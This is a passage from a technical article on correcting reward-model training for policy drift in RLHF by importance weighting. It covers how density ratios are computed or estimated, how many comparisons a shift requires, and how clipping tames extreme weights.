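with $p_{\text{RL}}$ the distribution of prompts in policy training and $p_{\text{RM}}$ the one in the reward model's data. Such differences occur in real pipelines. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took the reward model's prompts partly from API users and partly from their labelers, but ran PPO on API prompts only. If the labelers had written a fifth of the reward model's prompts, the factor would be 0 for those and 1.25 for the rest. That case is easy, because the origin of every prompt is on record. Usually nobody knows how probable a given prompt was under either distribution, and the developer would have to estimate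 the factor.

Some published gaps between datasets involve more than the prompts. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on preference datasets they were not trained on. A model trained on HelpSteer3 picked the preferred response in 79% of HelpSteer3's test pairs but in only 61% of the pairs from Anthropic Helpful. The same kind of model reached 73% on Anthropic Helpful after training on that dataset's own labels. The two datasets differ in prompts, responses and annotators, so these results don't show how much of the 12-point gap an accurate response ratio would close.

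### Pairs that are not two independent draws

The factor $\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2\mid x)$ means that one policy generated both responses independently. Ackermann and colleagues built their dataset this way, sampling two responses per prompt from one supervised model, but many preference datasets are built differently.

Often a developer samples several responses, scores them all and keeps an informative pair. Gui and colleagues use the best and the worst of $n$. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picks up to seven responses per prompt at fixed points of the score distribution, from the minimum to the maximum, and forms all 21 pairs. For best-and-worst pairs, order statistics give the joint density, with $Q_w$ and $Q_l$ the values of $Q$ for the winner and the loser:

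$$n(n-1)\,(Q_w-Q_l)^{n-2}\;\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x).$$

At $n=2$ this is an ordinary pair whose winner is the response with the higher score. At $n=8$, the number Gui and colleagues use in a dialogue experiment, the selection makes pairs with $Q_w-Q_l=0.9$ about 15 times as common as among ordinary pairs, and pairs with a difference of 0.2 about 560 times rarer. The product of ratios corrects for neither. Even if the policy hadn't moved at all and every ratio were 1, the weighted loss would be an average over easy comparisons, while the current policy's own responses often lie close together in quality. The correct weight divides by the selection factor as well, so it is enormous for the few close pairs. (Gui and colleagues avoid the problem because they derive a loss for exactly this kind of pair, whose minimizer is the best-of-$n$ policy.)

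A hard filter is worse than a tilt because it gives the excluded pairs zero probability under the data distribution, which violates the support condition. For example, *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, recommends pairs whose scores differ by 2 or 3 points and whose winner scores at least 8.

If model A wrote $y_1$ and model B wrote $y_2$, the denominator becomes $\pi_A(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_B(y_2\mid x)$. *AIR* also recommends pairing one response from the policy under training with one from elsewhere. Suppose the current policy wrote a padded response and the data policy wrote a terse one. The padded response needs no correction, so the pair's weight is $1\times 1/6$. Treating both responses as the data policy's would give a weight of 2, which is twelve times too large. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset that Zhou and colleagues use, includes responses from GPT-4 and Llama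 2, so the exact weight requires the probability that each source model gave to its own response. Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation that their method needs the data policy's density for every training pair.

Dependence between pairs does less harm than dependence within a pair. If annotators rank four independent responses to a prompt, the ranking yields six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. The weights are still correct because the two responses in each pair are independent draws. But the six pairs carry less information than six pairs with no shared responses, and a few responses with high ratios can account for even more of the total weight.

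### When the annotators differ

The label term cancels only if the annotators' standards stay the same. It still cancels when labels are noisy, because an annotator who picks the wrong response 10% of the time does so in both the numerator and the denominator, though the reward model then learns the noisy preferences. If standards change, the weight needs an extra factor that depends on the label. Suppose that annotators chose detailed over padded responses 60% of the time when the data were collected, and that the people the model now serves would do so 80% of the time. Pairs that the detailed response won then need an extra factor of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and pairs that the padded response won need 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Finding these factors requires new labels, which reweighting was meant to avoid.

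Kim and colleagues think the term for human preferences deserves the most attention. They argue that developers control how they collect prompts and responses and can reduce uncertainty there with more data, whereas people's judgments stay subjective and inconsistent, even for the same annotator at different times. Their method, a version of DPO, trains on the least favorable preference probability within a set range instead of reweighting toward one target. With their range parameter at 0.04, a pair that 70% of annotators decided one way enters the loss as 61% or 79%, whichever makes the loss larger. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, the method reduces to ordinary DPO. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same worst-case idea more widely, to guard against tasks that differ from the training data. Kim and colleagues object that a worst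 case over prompts and responses can put heavy weight on text that rarely occurs. Importance weighting has the opposite weakness, since it prepares the reward model for only one target.

There is some evidence that standards carry over from one group of annotators to another. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as those who had. This is a coarse test because the two models' outputs differed a lot in quality. Gold-model experiments can't test whether standards carry over, because the same model labels the data and grades the result, so the label term cancels.

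### One weight per pair or one per response

A loss on a single item needs a single ratio. *Beyond IPS* (2026), for example, fits a reward model to logged advertising impressions. Each impression has its own outcome, and its loss gets one density ratio. The Bradley–Terry loss can't be divided between the two responses in this way, because it depends on the difference between their scores. A pair can nevertheless get a weight that is linear in the ratios, the average of the two:

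$$w_{\text{mix}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\rho(x,y_1)+\rho(x,y_2)\big].$$

This is also an exact importance weight, but its target is pairs in which the current policy wrote one response and the data policy wrote the other. In the example, the weight of a padded–padded pair falls from 144 to 12, and the share of the total weight held by all such pairs falls from 36% to 3%. The weight of a terse–padded pair rises from 2 to 6.1, and the share held by those pairs rises from 12% to 37%.

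With the product, the loss measures how well the reward model ranks two responses that the current policy might write. Policy training needs this because advantages are relative to the current policy's average. With the average, the loss measures how well the reward model ranks the current policy's responses against the old ones. This is closer to what a developer wants to know when judging progress, and Gui and colleagues evaluate policies by their win rate against the reference model. The average also has much smaller extremes. But it can leave the reward model poor at telling a good padded answer from a bad padded one, and after this shift both answers are padded in 36% of the current policy's pairs.

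The opponent matters because a reward model's score is meaningful only relative to other scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a reward model therefore depends on the distribution of responses in its training data, whereas an ideal preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the winner directly, does not. With enough data, a correctly specified reward model loses this dependence, so the product and average weights lead to different results only when the model is misspecified.

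### Normalizing over the dataset or within each prompt

The weights average exactly 1 over everything the data policy might write, but not in a finite dataset. If the example happened to contain 20 padded–padded pairs instead of 25, the total weight would fall by about 7%. Dividing every weight by the dataset's average removes this fluctuation. The division multiplies the whole loss by a constant, so it doesn't change which reward model has the lowest loss. The target is still the current policy's pairs, over the whole mix of prompts.

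Normalizing within each prompt means dividing each pair's weight by the average weight of the pairs that share its prompt, so prompts with the same number of pairs get the same total weight. Suppose there are three pairs per prompt. On prompt A, the current policy still writes what the data policy wrote, and all three weights are 1. On prompt B, it has shifted as in the example, and the recorded pairs are one terse–terse and two terse–detailed, with weights that add up to 0.31. Dataset normalization gives prompt B 9% of the two prompts' combined weight. Prompt normalization gives it half, and its terse–detailed pairs weigh 1.37 each, although the current policy now answers that prompt with padding 60% of the time.

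Six responses drawn from the data policy include no padded one 74% of the time, as happened with prompt B. Dataset normalization gives most such prompts almost no weight and relies on the few prompts whose pairs contain padding. Prompt normalization lets every prompt contribute, but it only ranks a prompt's recorded pairs by how closely they resemble the current policy's output, even if none resembles it much. With one pair per prompt, it sets every weight to 1 and undoes the correction.

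Normalizing the weights within each prompt removes errors that affect the whole prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that a language model's confidence varies so much between prompts that even its own outputs get low likelihood weights on some of them, and they rescale the weights to compensate. An exact density ratio needs this less, because it is 1 on any prompt where the policy hasn't changed, however confident the model is. Normalizing would help an estimated ratio that is off by the same factor for every pair on a prompt. But it also cancels the prompt factor $p_{\text{RL}}(x)/p_{\text{RM}}(x)$, which is the same for all pairs that share a prompt, so a developer who has estimated this factor must apply it after normalizing.

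## Where do the density ratios come from?

A developer who still has the data policy can compute the density ratio of a recorded response exactly. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and give every possible next token a probability. The probability of a response with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The log of the density ratio is therefore a sum of differences:

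$$\log\rho(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi_i(t_k\mid x,t_{<k})-\log\pi_1(t_k\mid x,t_{<k})\Big].$$

The log of a pair's weight is the total of these sums for its two responses.

### Exact ratios

The data policy and the current policy each process the recorded text once and output the probability of every token in it, without generating new text. The data policy's probabilities never change, so the developer can store them and recompute only the current policy's. Ackermann and colleagues needed around 10 minutes on eight A100 GPUs to compute weights for their 278,496 pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model. Retraining the reward model took another 42 minutes, and each stage of policy training took 169 minutes because PPO has to generate new responses token by token.

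The spread of the log-ratio grows with the length of the response. Suppose each token's log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a typical token has become about 10% more or less likely, and the tokens vary independently. The variances then add, so the log-ratio of a response of $T$ tokens has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{T}$. One standard deviation changes the ratio by a factor of 2 for a 50-token summary and 24 for a 1,000-token answer. The weight of a pair is the product of two such ratios, which raises these factors to 2.7 and 87.

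Small mistakes add up in the same way. A per-token error of 0.01 that always has the same sign changes the ratio of a 500-token response by a factor of about 150. Both calculations therefore have to reproduce the conditions under which each model writes:

- Tokenizer. The same text split into different tokens has a different probability, so it is safest to store the exact tokens that the data policy wrote. If the two models have different vocabularies, the true probability of a text is a sum over every way of splitting it, and the usual split gives only an approximation.
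- Template. Each model needs the prompt in the format in which it answers prompts, including any system message.
- End token. The probability of a response includes the probability of stopping there. If the data policy would stop after a given answer 90% of the time and the current policy, which has learned to write more, only 10% of the time, leaving out the end token makes the ratio nine times too large.
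- Truncation. If a length limit cut the response off, the data policy never chose to stop, and the calculation must leave the end token out. Ackermann and colleagues limit outputs to 106 tokens in their chatbot experiments, so this can affect many responses.
- Temperature. This setting sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling. Ackermann and colleagues sampled their pairs at 1.0, while the policy wrote at 0.7 during training. A model that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at 1.0 gives them 0.88 and 0.12 at 0.7. A response that takes the likelier token in 50 such choices has a ratio of about 110 before any training has happened. Sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens altogether are worse, since text that the data policy could never write is missing from the data.
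- Numerical precision. The probability of a long response can be too small for a 32-bit number, so the calculation has to use logs. Even then, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent numbers between 64 and 128 only in steps of 0.5. Rounding four log-probabilities of about −100 can move a pair's log-weight by up to 1, which is a factor of 2.7.

A quick test is to compute both the numerator and the denominator with the data policy, using the sampling settings used to generate the data. Every ratio should be 1.

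### When the data policy is unknown

Many preference datasets don't come from one known model. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, train reward models on 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two chatbots. Arena's data include the name of the model behind each response, but many of these models are proprietary, and their owners don't publish the response probabilities needed for the denominator. Ackermann and colleagues leave such data to future work, and WPO avoids the denominator only by treating the data policy as uniform. The alternatives are to estimate the denominator or the whole ratio.

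The developer can estimate the denominator by fine-tuning a language model on all the dataset's responses, both winners and losers, and using its probabilities in place of the data policy's. This surrogate never fits perfectly. Averaged over the recorded responses, its log-probability is lower than the true one by the KL divergence of the data policy from the surrogate, so the log-ratios are too high on average. If the gap is 0.02 nats per token, the ratio is typically 2.7 times too large for a 50-token response and 55 times too large for a 200-token response. Normalizing the weights doesn't fix this, because the error grows with length, so long responses still get too much weight.

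The opposite error also occurs, because a surrogate partly memorizes its training responses and gives them too much probability, which makes their ratios too small. The usual precaution is to fit one surrogate on each half of the data and use it to score the other half.

### A classifier's odds as a ratio

A classifier makes it unnecessary to model either distribution. The current policy writes $n_i$ responses to the dataset's prompts, which takes no annotators, and the developer mixes them with $n_1$ recorded responses. A network then learns to output the probability $c(x,y)$ that a given response came from the current policy. By Bayes' rule, the best possible output is

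$$c(x,y)=\frac{n_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)}{n_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)+n_1\,\pi_1(y\mid x)}.$$

Dividing this by $1-c$ cancels the denominator and leaves the odds, so that

$$\rho(x,y)=\frac{n_1}{n_i}\cdot\frac{c(x,y)}{1-c(x,y)}.$$

In the example with terse, detailed and padded responses, a classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of sample outputs 0.14, 0.46 and 0.92, and the odds recover the ratios 1/6, 0.857 and 12. Large ratios are sensitive to small changes in the classifier's output. If it outputs 0.96 instead of 0.92 for padded responses, their ratio doubles to 24, and the weight of a pair of two padded responses rises from 144 to 576.

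If the new responses answer a different mix of prompts, the odds also include the prompt factor $p_{\text{RL}}(x)/p_{\text{RM}}(x)$, and multiplying the odds of a pair's two responses would count it twice. It is simpler to use the same prompts for both sets of responses, or to classify whole pairs.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, use the same formula with a different target. They train classifiers built on BERT, a small language model, to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, and the odds measure how much a response resembles those that people prefer. Unlike weights that correct for a change of policy, these weights depend on which response people preferred. The loss uses these classifiers and also emphasizes the hardest examples (distributionally robust optimization).

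A classifier's odds grow without limit as its output nears 1. Zhu and colleagues add $1/n$ to the denominator, where $n$ is the number of responses per prompt, so that no weight exceeds $n$. Ignoring the constants for each source's share of the data, with two responses per prompt an output of 0.9 gives a weight of 1.5 instead of 9, and an output of 0.5 gives 0.5 instead of 1. The added term keeps training stable, but the weight is no longer a density ratio.

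Their full method usually helped, but the weights alone had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues tested the weights without the robust loss on Mistral-7B, using three training objectives and two tasks. GPT-4o compared the outputs with reference responses. Weighting raised the win rate in three of the six cases and lowered it in the other three, in the worst case from 70.0% to 48.3%. On UltraFeedback, whose preferred responses come from several models, even the full method slightly lowered the scores of a DPO variant. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the mixed sources made the classifier less effective.

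### Fitting the ratio directly

Another family of methods fits a function $g(x,y)$ to the ratio itself. Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) minimizes the squared error over the recorded responses. The true ratio is unknown, but it drops out of the objective:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[(g-\rho)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[g^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[g\big]+\text{constant}.$$

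The middle term uses the identity $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\rho\,g]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[g]$, which is importance weighting in reverse. The developer can estimate both averages from samples it has. If $g$ is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best weights solve a system of linear equations.

If the features in the example only indicate whether a response is terse, detailed or padded, the solution for each kind is its share under the current policy divided by its share in the data, which is the exact ratio. uLSIF normally also penalizes large weights, which adds a constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.05, the padded ratio falls from 12 to 6, while the terse ratio falls only from 0.167 to 0.154. The penalty thus most distorts the largest ratios, which the correction depends on.

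KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, maximizes the average of $\log g$ over the current policy's responses, subject to $g$ averaging 1 over the recorded ones. Relative uLSIF estimates a ratio whose denominator mixes in some of the current policy's distribution, which keeps the ratio bounded. All three methods are more than a decade old and usually use features based on distances between data points. Distances between raw texts are not very informative, so in practice the methods need an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text.

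### Responses that a classifier can tell apart perfectly

Estimated ratios become unreliable when the old and new responses barely overlap. In the length example, the data policy's answers average 70 words and the late policy's 136, both with a standard deviation of 15. The exact log-ratio rises linearly by 0.29 per word and crosses zero at 103 words. With 50 answers from each policy, every old answer is shorter than every new one slightly under half the time. When that happens, a classifier can keep lowering its loss by making its slope steeper without limit. Its final slope then depends on when training stops or on the penalty for large parameters, and no longer reflects the true ratio.

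Real text usually has even less overlap, since responses differ in thousands of ways. The classifier gives nearly every recorded response an output close to zero. Suppose it outputs 0.0001 for one of them and 0.001 for another. Their log losses differ by only 0.0009, too little for training to get the outputs right, but one weight is ten times the other. Direct fitting has the same weakness. If $g$ stays near zero on the recorded responses, the uLSIF objective keeps falling as $g$ grows without limit on the new ones.

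Telescoping splits the jump into steps. With intermediate distributions $q_1,\dots,q_{K-1}$ between the data policy and the current one,

$$\rho=\frac{q_1}{\pi_1}\cdot\frac{q_2}{q_1}\cdots\frac{\pi_i}{q_{K-1}},$$

and the developer trains a classifier for each factor and adds up the log-odds. In the length example, five steps of 13.2 words put neighbouring distributions 0.39 nats apart, compared with 9.7 nats for the whole jump. The best classifier for one step is wrong about 33% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the whole jump, and these frequent errors are what make its odds measurable. Each step has a slope of 0.059 per word, and the five add up to 0.29.

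Saved checkpoints of the policy are natural intermediate distributions. However, the last classifier trains only on responses from late checkpoints, and the developer needs its output for the recorded responses, which are unlike them. This is harmless in the length example because a straight line extrapolates perfectly, but extrapolation may fail for text. Training one classifier to tell all the stages apart helps because its training data then include the recorded responses.

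For language models, most of the chain is unnecessary. A developer can compute the exact probability of any text under any model they hold, including a surrogate $\hat\pi$ fitted to the dataset. The only link that needs an estimate is the one to the unknown data policy:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_i}{\hat\pi}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_1}.$$

Likelihoods give $\pi_i/\hat\pi$ exactly. A classifier trained to separate the surrogate's samples from the recorded responses gives $\hat\pi/\pi_1$. These two sets overlap far more than the recorded responses and the current policy's responses do, because the surrogate was fitted to imitate the recorded responses. The classifier only has to correct the surrogate's errors, such as the one that grows with length.

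### Ratios in an embedding space

A density ratio is affected by every change in the text, including changes that annotators don't care about. Suppose the data policy began 90% of its answers with "Sure" and 10% with "Certainly", the current policy does the reverse, and nothing else has changed. The exact weights are 81 for pairs with two "Certainly" answers, 1 for mixed pairs and 1/81 for pairs with two "Sure" answers. These weights reduce the effective sample size of 100,000 comparisons to about 1,500, although the old reward model was as accurate on the new responses as on the old ones.

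Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, analyze a way around this for binary classification. Their method learns an embedding from the labelled data, uses a classifier to estimate the density ratio between the two distributions of embeddings, and fits a predictor with the resulting weights. An embedding is sufficient if the label depends on the input only through it. The weighted loss then still has the right average, and the ratio of the two embedding distributions is the average of the full ratio over all inputs with the same embedding. In the "Sure" example, a sufficient embedding can ignore the opening word, which makes every weight 1.

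Jiao and colleagues prove two kinds of gain. The first is in how fast the error shrinks as the number $n$ of examples grows. For inputs with $p$ features, an embedding with $d$ features and a smoothness parameter $\beta$ for the functions to be estimated, their upper bound on the excess risk improves from order

$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+p)}\quad\text{to}\quad n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With $\beta=2$ and $p=100$, halving the first bound takes $2^{52}$ times as much data. With $d=5$, halving the second takes 23 times as much. The other gain holds for a fixed embedding and a fixed predictor with finitely many parameters. There the expected excess risk shrinks like a constant divided by $n$, and weighting in the embedding space makes the constant strictly smaller, provided the full weights vary in a way that matters to the fit. On six synthetic and real datasets, their method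 had the highest average accuracy of four variants that they compared. None of this involved preference pairs, although the loss was logistic, like Bradley–Terry's.

Estimating ratios from embeddings works only if the embedding keeps the features that the labels depend on. Suppose an embedding captures the topic and the amount of information but not padding, so that detailed and padded responses look alike. Together they make up 40% of the data and 90% of the current policy's output, so both get a ratio of 2.25, when the true ratios are 0.857 for detailed responses and 12 for padded ones. The reward model then trains as if the policy wrote 79% detailed and 11% padded responses, while it actually writes 30% and 60%. Pairs of two padded responses get 1.3% of the total weight instead of the correct 36%.

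The assumption behind the weights also fails. Of the old responses that share this embedding, 88% are detailed, and annotators would mostly prefer these to terse ones. Of the new responses that share it, 33% are detailed, and annotators may well prefer the terse answer. The relationship between embeddings and labels has changed even though the annotators have not, and no weight based on the embedding can correct for that. Jiao and colleagues include this loss of information as a separate term in their general error bound.

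This failure is more likely with reward models because an obvious choice of embedding is the reward model's own last layer, which was trained on the old comparisons. If padding was rare in those comparisons, the layer may hardly represent it, and a policy can exploit features that the layer doesn't represent. A general-purpose text embedding doesn't have this particular blind spot, but it encodes many features that don't affect preferences.

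### Weights learned toward a target set

Another approach ignores likelihoods and searches for weights that make the reward model do well on a small target set of labelled comparisons. Driss and colleagues start with a weight of 1 for every training pair, train the reward model for a while and measure its loss on the target set. They then differentiate back through the training steps to compute the metagradient, which is how the target loss would change if each pair's weight rose slightly. They adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the target loss, without letting any go below zero. Each metagradient typically covers 5 to 10% of a training run. Differentiating through only a step or so, as some earlier methods did, made the results much worse.

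Driss and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the Arena comparisons and used as their target 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and code, labelled by experts or automatic checks. On another 6,796 pairs of the same kind, the unweighted reward model had a loss of 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. They also compared their weights with methods that estimate how much each training pair helps on the target and drop the least helpful ones. In that comparison, the loss was 0.578 with learned weights and 0.619 with TRAK, the best selection method. When the selection methods dropped many pairs, the preferred response in the remaining pairs tended to be the longer one, and Driss and colleagues suggest that this taught the reward model to judge responses by length.

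Separate weights for each pair can't be applied to new pairs, so they also trained a function with 4,609 parameters that predicts the weight from embeddings of the prompt and both responses. It did about as well as separate weights. A function learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 pairs also improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, including when those models were trained on the full Arena set, most of which was not used to fit the function.

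Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, combine a target set with a prior guess about data quality. Their starting weight for example $j$ is

$$w_j^0=\exp(u_j-\gamma\,q_j).$$

Here $u_j$ is the variance of the reward model's predictions when parts of the network are switched off at random, and $q_j$ is the distance between the label and the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. Examples get more weight when the model is unsure about them and less when it disagrees with their labels. A second stage adjusts the weights to lower the loss on about 3,500 validation examples, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values.

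On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, ordinary training scored 85.3%. The starting weights alone gave 86.4%, the second stage alone 89.1% and both together 90.2%. Ordinary training also used the validation examples as training data, so the gain doesn't simply come from having more labels. Zhang and colleagues then relabelled a preference dataset with their reward model and trained a policy on it with DPO. They also trained a policy with labels from the ordinary reward model. A separate reward model scored the first policy's outputs higher 61.2% of the time.

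To save computation, Zhang and colleagues learned one weight for each of their five source datasets. The average weight of HelpSteer2, which people annotated, rose from 0.26 to 0.32 during training, while that of OffsetBias, built to counter common biases in judge models, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. These weights can change the mix of datasets, but a padded response and a terse one in the same dataset still get the same weight.

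Learned weights don't require knowing the data policy, so they can be used when the sources of the data are unknown. But they target a set of expert comparisons, which represents a subject area or a standard of judgment and stays the same while the policy changes. The responses in this set come from other models, so they may not show habits that the policy has picked up during training. Learned weights also depend on the labels. When Driss and colleagues mixed in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, training lowered the weights of these pairs. A density ratio doesn't depend on the labels, so it would leave a bot's random choice at full weight if the current policy was likely to write both responses.

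To correct for policy drift this way, the target set would have to consist of labelled pairs from the current policy, and annotators would have to label new ones whenever the policy had moved far enough. This might not take many labels, though. Driss and colleagues split a fixed budget of science, mathematics and code pairs, using 250 as the target set and the rest as ordinary training data. At every budget they tried, this worked better than training on all of the pairs.

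## How are extreme weights controlled, and at what cost?

Even with exact density ratios, a few comparisons can dominate the fit. The usual remedies shrink the largest weights, which makes the fit more stable but biases it toward the old data.

### Effective sample size

Suppose the losses on $N$ pairs vary independently with the same variance $s^2$. Their weighted average, $\sum w_i\ell_i/\sum w_i$, has variance $s^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while an ordinary average of $n$ losses has variance $s^2/n$. The effective sample size is the $n$ that makes the two equal:

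$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With equal weights it is $N$, and when one pair holds nearly all the weight it is close to 1. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, work with the fraction $n_{\text{eff}}/N$. They prove that it approaches a fixed value as the dataset grows. For single responses this value is

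$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\rho^2]}=\frac{1}{1+\chi^2},$$

which is 1 divided by the square of Tang and colleagues' coverage coefficient.

In the example with terse, detailed and padded responses,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\rho^2]=\frac{0.10^2}{0.60}+\frac{0.30^2}{0.35}+\frac{0.60^2}{0.05}=7.47,$$

and the effective size is 13.4% of the responses. Padded responses alone contribute 7.2 of the 7.47. The two responses in a pair are independent, so the fractions multiply, and the effective size for pairs is 1.8%. That is why 10,000 comparisons count as about 180.

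Maia Polo and Vicente also connect the fraction to how well a model trained with weights generalizes. They adapt a known bound for losses between 0 and 1, in which the gap between the true loss on the target and the weighted loss on the data is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}/N}}\;N^{-3/8},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a term for the complexity of the model. The first factor is 7.5 in the example. That is much milder than the factor of 144, the largest weight, in the bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove. Still, offsetting a factor of 7.5 would take more than 200 times as many pairs.

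Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that adding input features can lower the effective sample size but never raise it. This is another reason to compute the weights from a small embedding, as Jiao and colleagues do.

### How many pairs a shift requires

Effective sample size depends on the squares of the weights, so a few enormous weights can make it very low even when the estimate is usable. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found a better measure of how much data a shift requires. Let $L$ be the KL divergence of the target distribution from the data distribution, which is the average log-weight of pairs generated by the current policy. If the log-weights of these pairs are mostly close to $L$, the estimate needs about $e^L$ pairs from the data distribution, and far fewer are not enough.

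The sufficient half of the theorem covers samples larger than the threshold. With $n=e^{L+t}$ pairs, the error in the weighted average $I_n$ of a function $f$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,|I_n-I|\;\le\;\|f\|\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P\big(\log w>L+t/2\big)}\right),$$

where $I$ is the true average under the target, $\|f\|$ the root mean square of $f$ there, and the probability is for pairs from the current policy. The necessary half uses the fact that exact weights average 1. With only $n=e^{L-t}$ pairs, the average weight $\bar w$ in the dataset almost always falls short:

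$$P\big(\bar w\ge 1-\delta\big)\;\le\;e^{-t/2}+\frac{P\big(\log w\le L-t/2\big)}{1-\delta}.$$

In one of their examples, the data come from 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is about 3,700 samples, whereas a calculation based on the variance of the weights gives 2.8 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the difference to averaging the logarithm of the weights, which dampens the effect of rare, very large ones. The gap between the two measures, $e^{\text{KL}}$ and $1+\chi^2$, can be arbitrarily large. For pairs in the padding example, they are 12.6 and 56.

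The threshold only marks where the estimate starts to work. The same paper uses the theorem to derive an error bound that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, so guaranteeing a tenfold smaller error takes 10,000 times the data. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that their bounds may not be tight, so less data may be enough in practice.

A response's log-weight is the sum of one log-ratio per token, and these terms are roughly independent. As the response gets longer, the KL divergence tends to grow in proportion to its length, while the spread of the log-weight tends to grow only with the square root of length. The condition that log-weights lie close to $L$ is therefore plausible for long text. Ackermann and colleagues trained on 278,496 pairs, or about $e^{12.5}$, which is enough to cover a shift of about 12.5 nats per pair, or a little over 6 per response. Their policies moved by tens of nats.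 At 20 nats per response, or 40 per pair, the theorem requires about $e^{40}$ pairs, or $2\times10^{17}$.

If the log-weights in such a dataset are roughly normal, they average −40 with a standard deviation of 9. The largest of the 278,496 weights would be around 1, and their average, which should be 1, would be around 1/100,000. One or two pairs would hold most of the total weight, so the reward model would in effect learn only from those.

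The theorem describes the worst case. If the kinds of pairs missing from the dataset had the same average loss as the kinds it contains, normalized weights would give the right answer with any number of pairs. But equal weights would too, so the correction would be unnecessary.

### Support in theory and in practice

A language model's output layer (a softmax) gives every token a nonzero probability, which makes the weighted loss unbiased. This means the loss is correct on average over all the datasets that the data policy might have produced, but it can still be far off on the single dataset that a developer has.

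Suppose that the current policy uses a trick in half its responses, and that the data policy used it in one response per million. The exact density ratio for these responses is 500,000. If the dataset has 278,496 pairs, or 556,992 responses, there is a 57% chance that none of them uses the trick, and the dataset then contains no information about half of the current policy's responses. Otherwise, one or a few responses use it, each with a ratio of 500,000. The weighted loss is correct on average across such datasets, but neither kind of dataset gives a useful reward model.

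In the more common situation, the effective sample size gives no warning. All the recorded responses have a ratio of 0.5, so the formula reports an effective size of 100%. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose another diagnostic, which averages the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples. They trust the estimate when this average is below a threshold such as 0.01, but they also give almost the same case as a counterexample. In the padding example the share is 144/10,000, or 0.014, which is slightly too high. In the trick example the share is tiny, so the estimate passes the check.

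They prefer this share to the estimated variance of the weighted average, which they prove is a flawed test. In the coin example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from 1 sample to 1 million, even at sample sizes where the weighted average was badly wrong, because the sample contained none of the large weights that would have revealed the problem.

A developer with exact ratios can also check that the average weight is near 1. When the trick is missing from the data, the average for pairs is 0.25. This check doesn't work if the weights come from an estimate that was itself scaled to average 1.

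The number of pairs needed can also be calculated separately for each kind of pair. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that it then depends on the KL divergence of the target restricted to that kind. In the example, pairs of two padded responses make up 1 in 400 of the data, so their restricted KL divergence is $\log 400$. The number of pairs needed is well above 400, which is only the average wait for the first such pair. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) builds on this restricted version and seeks a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

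### Clipping, relative weights and flattening

The number of old comparisons is fixed, but a developer can change the target. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that a necessary sample size also implies a limit on the divergence that a fixed sample can handle, and suggests tempering to get below that limit. Clipping, relative weights and flattening all reduce the divergence by replacing the current policy's pairs with a target closer to the old data. Below, $P_1$ and $P_i$ are the probabilities of a pair under the data policy and the current policy, and $w=P_i/P_1$.

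Clipping sets a ceiling $c$:

$$w_{\text{clip}}=\min(w,\,c).$$

Clipping the weights at $c$ fits the reward model to a distribution proportional to $\min(P_i,\,c\,P_1)$. With a ceiling of 10, the weight of a padded–padded pair falls from 144 to 10, and that of a detailed–padded pair falls only from 10.3 to 10. The effective sample size rises from 1.8% to 10.6%. Padded–padded pairs' share of the loss falls from 36% to 3.8%, so the loss puts little pressure on the reward model to learn which of two padded answers is better. Nguyen and colleagues also clip their weights in DPO.

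The effect of clipping depends on where the ceiling applies. If the developer clips each response's ratio at $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, the largest pair weight is again 10, but only padded–padded pairs reach it. Their share is then 8% and the effective size is 16%.

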